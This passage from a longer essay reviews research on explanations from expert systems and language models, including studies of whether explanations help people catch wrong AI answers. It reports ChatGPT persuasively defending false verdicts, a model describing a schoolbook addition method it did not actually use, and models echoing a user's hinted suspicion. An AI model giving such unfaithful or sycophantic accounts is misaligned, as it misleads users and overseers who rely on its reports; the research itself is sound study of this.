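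Swartout considered inferring the principles behind a program from the finished program itself. He expected this to be ambiguous and thought it would need as much stored knowledge as writing the program. A language model's after-the-fact explanations have the same ambiguity, since many reasons can fit one answer, but the model can write them without any checked body of knowledge.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, show how easily a model can argue both sides of a claim. They took 200 claims that people had written to fool fact-checkers, half of them true and half false. For each claim, they gave ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version, now long out of date) ten Wikipedia passages. They asked it to explain why the claim was true and, separately, why it was false, so in one of the two requests they were always asking it to defend something untrue.

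One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued that this was false, citing proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft had already been there. It then wrote that Neptune's 14 known moons contradict the claim of more than 13.

The passages improved ChatGPT's own verdicts. When Si and colleagues asked it only whether each claim was true, it was right 59.5 per cent of the time without the passages and 78 per cent with them. But more than a fifth of the explanations it wrote with the passages supported the wrong verdict. Giving a model sources doesn't tie its reasoning to them in the way that XPLAIN's record tied a justification to its facts.

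### Explanations and sources

Si and colleagues then tested whether people check claims more accurately with ChatGPT's explanations or with the passages themselves. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims. Accuracy was 59 per cent for people who saw only the claims, 73 per cent for those with the passages and 74 per cent for those with an explanation. People took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages.

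The averages hide a large difference between claims that ChatGPT judged correctly and those it got wrong. The last column applies the measure of discrimination used for Palod's experiment, counting people as accepting ChatGPT's verdict when they reached the same one:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right (%) | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong (%) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
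| Claim only | 61 | 49 | 10 |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 | 33 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87 | 35 | 22 |

When the explanation was wrong, people accepted it 65 per cent of the time, so they were right less often than if they had guessed at random. Some wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the subject and so trusted ChatGPT.

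People were as accurate overall with the explanation as with the passages only because ChatGPT was right fairly often. If their accuracy in each column stayed the same, overall accuracy would be equal with a model that was right about 70 per cent of the time, and the explanation would do better with a more accurate model. This is a good argument for explanations from today's stronger models, but it doesn't address the answers they still get wrong, which people might accept even more readily from a model with a good reputation. The figures for wrong explanations are also imprecise, because each person saw only four or five on average.

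A fourth group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side. This reduced overreliance, as the two-sided explanation seemed to do in Palod's experiment, but the group was not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the passages. A fifth group saw both the passages and an explanation that cited them. They also relied less on wrong explanations, but were no more accurate than people with the passages alone.

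*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations and sources with newer systems and more people. The researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. The participants looked for sources to check the details, and took contradictions within an explanation as a sign that the answer might be unreliable.

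In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Kim and colleagues had prepared its responses in advance with the commercial assistants ChatGPT and Perplexity, so that they could control whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it included links to sources. Every participant saw all these variations. By "explanation" they mean details that support the answer, whether or not these describe how the model reached it, so they were testing justifications.

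| Feature of the response | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Sources | Rose, but less than with an explanation | Fell |

As Ye and Johnson's results with auditors would lead us to expect, explanations increased people's reliance on the answers. They did so even when the answers were wrong. Sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Explanations and sources each made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

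Some of the explanations contradicted themselves, and people relied less on wrong answers with these explanations than with consistent ones or none. Kim and colleagues used contradictions that had arisen naturally, rather than adding them to otherwise identical texts, so the inconsistent explanations may have differed in other ways. A visible contradiction, like the one about Neptune's moons, would plausibly put readers on their guard, but wrong answers do not always come with one.

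Sources can also give false reassurance. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rarely clicked on links, and an evaluation of AI search engines that found many inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. In *What if you said that differently?* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2024), in-depth reasoning and references to the source text increased people's reported trust and understanding. But that part of the study used only correct answers, so the result doesn't show whether people would have trusted wrong ones as much.

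### Whether the reader can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify whether the answer is correct. On this account, explanations often fail because even a perfectly faithful description of how the system reached its answer usually doesn't help with this.

In their clearest example, an AI draws a path through a maze to show that the maze can be solved. Finding a path can take a long search, but anyone can check one by following it with a finger. If the path goes through a wall, they know to ignore it and solve the maze alone. People can therefore benefit even from an AI that is worse at mazes than they are.

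Highlighting text does not always let a reader verify an AI's answer. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can verify the answer from the highlight alone. Fok and Weld contrast this with a film review that praises the special effects but concludes that the film was terrible. An AI that wrongly labels the review positive might highlight the praise. The highlighting could show exactly what influenced the AI, but a reader who looked only at those words would agree with the label.

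To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from published studies by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people and an AI together did better than either could alone. The combination did better in all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification. It did not in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three, people had also managed it with just the AI's answer and its stated confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged the explanations after the results were published. The evidence would be more convincing if someone rated the explanations first and then predicted the experiments' results.

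The later results mostly support Fok and Weld. In Kim's experiment, sources gave people a way to check answers and reduced reliance on wrong ones, while explanations increased that reliance. In Si's, people with the passages were best at telling ChatGPT's right verdicts from its wrong ones. The effect of contradictions is less clear support, because an answer may be right even when its explanation contains a contradiction, as Fok and Weld point out about bad explanations in general.

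Si's fifth group shows that having the means to verify isn't enough. These people had ChatGPT's verdict, its explanation and the passages it cited, yet they were no more accurate than people given only the passages, who scored 73 per cent. ChatGPT alone scored 78 per cent. The ten passages averaged 188 words each, and for nearly a fifth of the claims they lacked some of the necessary evidence. Checking a claim could mean reading almost 1,900 words, which is far harder than checking a path through a maze.

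Ye and Johnson's findings are also compatible with Fok and Weld's argument, because the study measured the auditors' belief in the advice. Justifications can persuade people even when they cannot readily verify the advice, so Fok and Weld would expect the auditors to become more convinced without becoming better at spotting bad advice.

Their argument also bears on the dispute over faithfulness. For a single decision, they consider it more important that an explanation be verifiable than that it be faithful. A physician could do better with an after-the-fact explanation she can check than with a raw transcript she can't.

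Justification is therefore likely to help when it points to facts outside the model's own text, the reader knows enough to judge whether the answer follows from them, checking takes less work than solving the problem afresh, and the reader actually checks. In an invented example, the assistant might advise covering gram-negative rods because J. Smith's medication record lists a corticosteroid and the hospital's meningitis guideline lists steroids as a reason for wider treatment. The physician can open both documents and see in a minute or two whether they contain what the assistant claims.

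Even this would not prove that the assistant had chosen the best drug. Fok and Weld make a similar point with a maze that has three exits. They expect people who are asked which exit is nearest to need the shortest paths to all three, because a path to only one is little help. The physician would likewise need to see how the recommended drug compares with the alternatives.

A justification for leaving something out is harder to check. Finding a steroid in the record confirms that J. Smith was prescribed one, but finding none doesn't prove that J. Smith took none. Suppose the assistant writes that J. Smith's overall condition makes a gram-negative infection too unlikely to treat. An experienced specialist might say the same and be right, but the physician has no document to check the statement against and would have to weigh the whole case herself. The cultures may settle the question, but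 only a day or more after she has had to choose the drugs.

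## Trials of dialogue as a remedy

J. Smith's physician can still ask the assistant to say more when she has no document to check a claim against. MYCIN's WHY command always meant the same thing, whatever she wanted to know, whereas a colleague would work out what was puzzling her and try again if the first answer didn't help.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on explanation, uses the linguists' term "common ground" for the understanding that two speakers share. The wording of an explanation has to rely on this shared understanding. What the speaker leaves out also matters, because explaining something the listener already knows may make them wonder whether they had understood it.

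William Swartout, who had built XPLAIN, worked on this problem with Johanna Moore. Their paper *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (1989) describes a program that plans each explanation and records the goal, strategy and assumptions behind it. The program uses this record when the user asks a follow-up question or doesn't understand.

### From "Why?" to "Huh?"

In *Explainable Expert Systems*, the final report of a University of Southern California project, Cécile Paris follows in detail one exchange between a user and a program that gives advice on improving LISP programs. The user has asked to make a program easier to maintain, and the adviser recommends replacing the command *setq* with *setf*. Both commands store a value, but *setq* can only store it under a simple name, while *setf* can also store it inside a larger structure, such as in the first half of a pair.

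The adviser started from the goal that the user decide to make the replacement. It searched a library of strategies and found one with a required part, recommending the replacement, and two optional parts, persuading the user and making sure the user knew how to do it. It left out the optional parts, so the user saw only a one-sentence recommendation.

When the user typed "Why?", the adviser tried to persuade the user by connecting the replacement with one of the user's goals. Six of the adviser's goals led to the replacement, from making that change up to improving the program in general. The adviser could infer that the user shared two of them, improving the program and making it easier to maintain. It chose maintainability, the more specific of the two, to avoid spelling out reasoning the user already knew. It replied that it was trying to improve maintainability by making changes that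 improve maintainability, and that replacing *setq* with *setf* was one of these.

That is nearly circular, and the user typed "Why?" again. Paris points out that the second question is ambiguous. It could mean "why does this replacement make a program easier to maintain?", "why are you using changes of this kind?" or "why are you trying to improve maintainability?" MYCIN would have answered the last of these, because its WHY command always moved up to the next goal. Most people would mean the first, since they are asking about the last thing they read.

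The adviser had saved its previous reply as a tree that showed the purpose of each part, and its current focus was the claim about *setq* and *setf*. It therefore explained that a change improves maintainability if the new command is more general than the old one, and that *setf* works with more kinds of variable.

The adviser could give this reason because, like XPLAIN's programs, it came with a record of how its steps followed from general principles. The software that generated the adviser had found no method for "changes that improve maintainability", so it replaced the phrase with its definition and recorded the substitution. That definition became the answer to the second "Why?"

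The user then asked what a "generalized variable" was, got a definition, and typed "Huh?", without specifying what was unclear. The record included the adviser's attempt to explain the term by defining it, so the adviser chose another strategy for the same goal and gave examples.

It is often unclear which part of an explanation a typed question refers to. Moore and Swartout (1990), in *Pointing*, let users point at the part instead, which works only if the program has recorded how it built that part. *Generating Interactive Explanations* describes a related program that let users interrupt an explanation and resumed it afterwards.

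Paris writes that such explanations are "always guaranteed to be accurate" because the program generates them from the knowledge it works with. Barring a bug, they accurately describe what the program did, but the knowledge itself may be wrong. Paris concedes that some programmers would deny that *setf* makes a program easier to maintain, and argues that showing the reason is critical in such cases.

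The project produced several small demonstration systems, including one for cardiologists in intensive care. Paris describes how these systems worked but reports no test of whether users understood more or made better decisions. The argument for dialogue relied on such examples and on studies of human advisers, who go back and forth with a novice until they reach a solution the novice understands and accepts.

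### What a later answer is based on

A language-model assistant largely avoids MYCIN's fixed reply. The physician can ask why steroids matter in meningitis, ask why the assistant considered them before alcoholism, or type "Huh?", and each question will get its own answer. If she says she knows what a compromised host is, the assistant can skip that explanation.

The assistant has no stored plan of its earlier explanations, but it can answer many follow-up questions without one because its input includes the conversation so far. If its last message was a definition, for example, it can tell that from the text and try an example next.

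It is harder for the model to answer a question about how it reached its answer. It has to write a new explanation from what is in the conversation, which includes the facts of the case, its answer and, if the product keeps it there, the reasoning transcript. The conversation does not include the computation inside the network, and the model may not be able to describe that computation.

A clear example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, added 36 and 59. They found that the model ran two computations in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other determined that its last digit was 5, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

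When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers had traced the model's computation, and it did not work that way. This is probably because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing sums during training.

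This example is one small sum, and the tracing method captures only part of what happens in a network. The model also answered without writing anything down first. If it had added the columns in a transcript, its later description could have repeated those steps, but as the hint tests showed, the written steps might not have produced the answer.

The schoolbook method is a false answer to "How did you get 95?" but a good answer to "Why is it 95?", because anyone can add the columns, carry the 1 and confirm the result. Similarly, a physician can learn something useful by asking about meningitis even if the assistant can't report how it chose its list of organisms. If she asks which entries in J. Smith's notes bear on steroid treatment, the assistant may make a mistake, but she can find it by checking the notes. If she asks what made the assistant decide against *E. coli*, she can't check the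 reply against anything except, perhaps, the transcript. When Hao and colleagues asked models about Einstein's absence, the models mostly gave respectable reasons unrelated to the inserted sentence.

Follow-up questions can also change a language model's advice. A question to the LISP adviser produced only more explanation, because another part of the system had already determined the recommendation. But a physician who asks a language model "Shouldn't we cover *E. coli*?" has given it a hint, much like the ones that changed thousands of answers in Young's study. If the model's next answer supports covering *E. coli*, it may only be repeating her suspicion. She would reveal less of that suspicion by asking which organisms would be most dangerous to miss.

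### Questions about a loan decision

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether conversation helps people judge an AI's advice. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) Each of the 306 participants decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history. They first decided alone. They could then change their decision after seeing the prediction of an AI model that was right 70 per cent of the time.

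One group got no explanation of the prediction. The other four had access to the same five kinds of explanation, including a ranking of the facts that mattered most to the prediction and the smallest change to the applicant's profile that would have reversed it. One group opened the explanations from tabs on a dashboard. Two used a scripted chat with buttons and menus, and one of these chats kept returning to the facts the participant had relied on in the first decision. The last group could type any question to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which chose a suitable explanation and put it into words.

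He and colleagues report how often people ended up agreeing with the AI and how often they were right. These two figures are enough to work out how many right and wrong predictions people accepted. In the GPT-4 group, people agreed with the AI in 89 decisions out of 100 and were right in 63. Since the AI was right in 70, they must have accepted 61 of its 70 right predictions and 28 of its 30 wrong ones. The first three columns below come from this calculation, and discrimination is again the first column minus the second:

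| Kind of explanation | Right predictions accepted (%) | Wrong predictions accepted (%) | Discrimination | Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong (%) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 70 | 6 | 57 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 86 | 85 | 1 | 29 | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 90 | 87 | 3 | 23 | 52 |
| Scripted chat about the person's own reasons | 85 | 85 | 0 | 26 | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 87 | 93 | −6 | 11 | 62 |

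No group was very good at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Every kind of explanation made people accept more of the AI's predictions, both right and wrong. Overall accuracy ranged from 62 to 67 per cent across groups, without significant differences. Every group would have done better by always agreeing with the AI.

The explanations had the clearest effect on people who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong prediction from the AI. Without an explanation, these people kept their answer more than half the time. All four kinds of explanation lowered that rate significantly, and the GPT-4 chat lowered it significantly more than the dashboard did. The exact percentages are imprecise because the AI was wrong about only three applicants in ten, and the measure includes only those cases that the person had first judged correctly.

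He and colleagues found no significant difference in how well people thought they understood the AI, although they write in the paper's summary that the conversational version improved understanding. They also measured understanding more directly, by comparing the three facts each person named as most important with the facts that carried the most weight in the prediction. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse on this measure than each of the other three groups given explanations. It also spent the longest on the task, although part of that time was probably waiting, since each loan decision took an average of 13 calls to the language model.

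He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. They found that people who reported more understanding and trust also relied too much on the AI. This finding is consistent with such an illusion but doesn't prove it. People who generally tend to trust automation also reported more understanding and relied more on the AI, so that tendency could explain much of the link.

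The scripted chat that returned to people's own reasons was a sensible attempt to prevent this. It was meant to make them compare their thinking with the AI's, and so question both. It did not significantly improve trust or reliance compared with the ordinary scripted chat.

Fluent answers from the GPT-4 assistant did not help people catch the AI's mistakes, even though the assistant could draw on the output of real explanation tools. An assistant that answers questions about its own decision may have only the conversation to draw on, which is partly why the experiment is discouraging for dialogue as a remedy.

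In other respects it was a poor test of what Moore and Swartout had in mind. Participants had to look at two or more kinds of explanation in each conversation, whether or not anything puzzled them. A physician who asks why steroids matter wants to know the answer, so she might pay more attention to it. The GPT-4 group was also an addition to the study's original plan, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A newer model might describe the tools' output more accurately, but it might also be more persuasive when the prediction is wrong.

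### Stepping through arithmetic

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with displays that allow more limited interaction. Users press buttons to move forward and back through a finished solution, but they can't ask questions about it. If they don't understand a step, going back to it shows them the same words, whereas the LISP adviser would have given an example instead.

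The participants were 125 undergraduates at two American universities. Each checked ten solutions to school arithmetic problems. The solutions were four to seven steps long, and participants had to say whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Nine contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a wrong unit conversion.

Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four formats: ordinary step-by-step text, the same text shown one step at a time, lines of simplified computer code, or a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the next. The last three also had a summary of the problem beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour throughout.

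| Format | Judged correctly whether the solution was right (%) | Located the wrong step (%) | Average time per solution (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Text in steps | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |

People did better at both tasks with each of the three interactive formats than with ordinary text, and these differences were statistically significant. The three formats did not differ significantly from one another in how well people judged solutions. People using them were also a few seconds faster, but no two formats differed significantly in time.

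The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because each person saw only one correct solution. Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 per cent, more than any group achieved. The experiment therefore can't separate people who were better at spotting errors from people who were just more suspicious. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that an even split would have taken 18 problems, which they thought would tire people out. They still conclude that the interactive formats encourage more appropriate reliance, but the data can't show that with so few correct solutions.

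The second column is better evidence, because a suspicious person still has to name the wrong step. A guess would be right between 14 and 25 per cent of the time, as there are four to seven steps to choose from. The improvement from 66 per cent with ordinary text to 85 per cent with the diagram is large. The paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which must surely be a copying error in at least one place, but the separate comparisons with ordinary text don't depend on it.

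The cause of the improvement is less clear. The interactive formats added the summary, the colours and the new layout as well as the buttons, so the buttons may have contributed little. The colours and the summary make it easy to compare a number in the solution with the same number in the problem, which is the kind of quick check that Fok and Weld recommend. This could also explain why these formats helped when the explicit plans that Lim and colleagues tested did not, since a plan placed above the steps gives readers nothing to compare the numbers with.

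A display like this might help J. Smith's physician if the assistant's reasoning linked each statement to an entry in the notes, because she could see at once that no entry supported "no steroids." But the participants were checking arithmetic, and the problems contained everything they needed.

### Questioning a transcript

Neither experiment had people question a reasoning model about its transcript. Participants in He's experiment asked about a separate prediction model, and those in Zhou's asked no questions. Hao and colleagues did question reasoning models about their answers, but they asked the questions themselves and already knew what they had inserted.

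To test dialogue directly, researchers would have to show people a mix of right and wrong answers, each with its transcript, and let only some of the people ask questions. They could tell some questioners to ask about the subject and others to ask how the model reached its answer. They would also need to vary whether the model still had its transcript when it replied, because without it the model can only give an after-the-fact explanation of its reasoning.

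Trials of dialogue would have to track the assistant's answers as well as the people's. A physician who doubts a correct recommendation might press the assistant until it changes its answer. Her final decision would then be wrong, but researchers who compared it only with the assistant's last message would count the two as agreeing.
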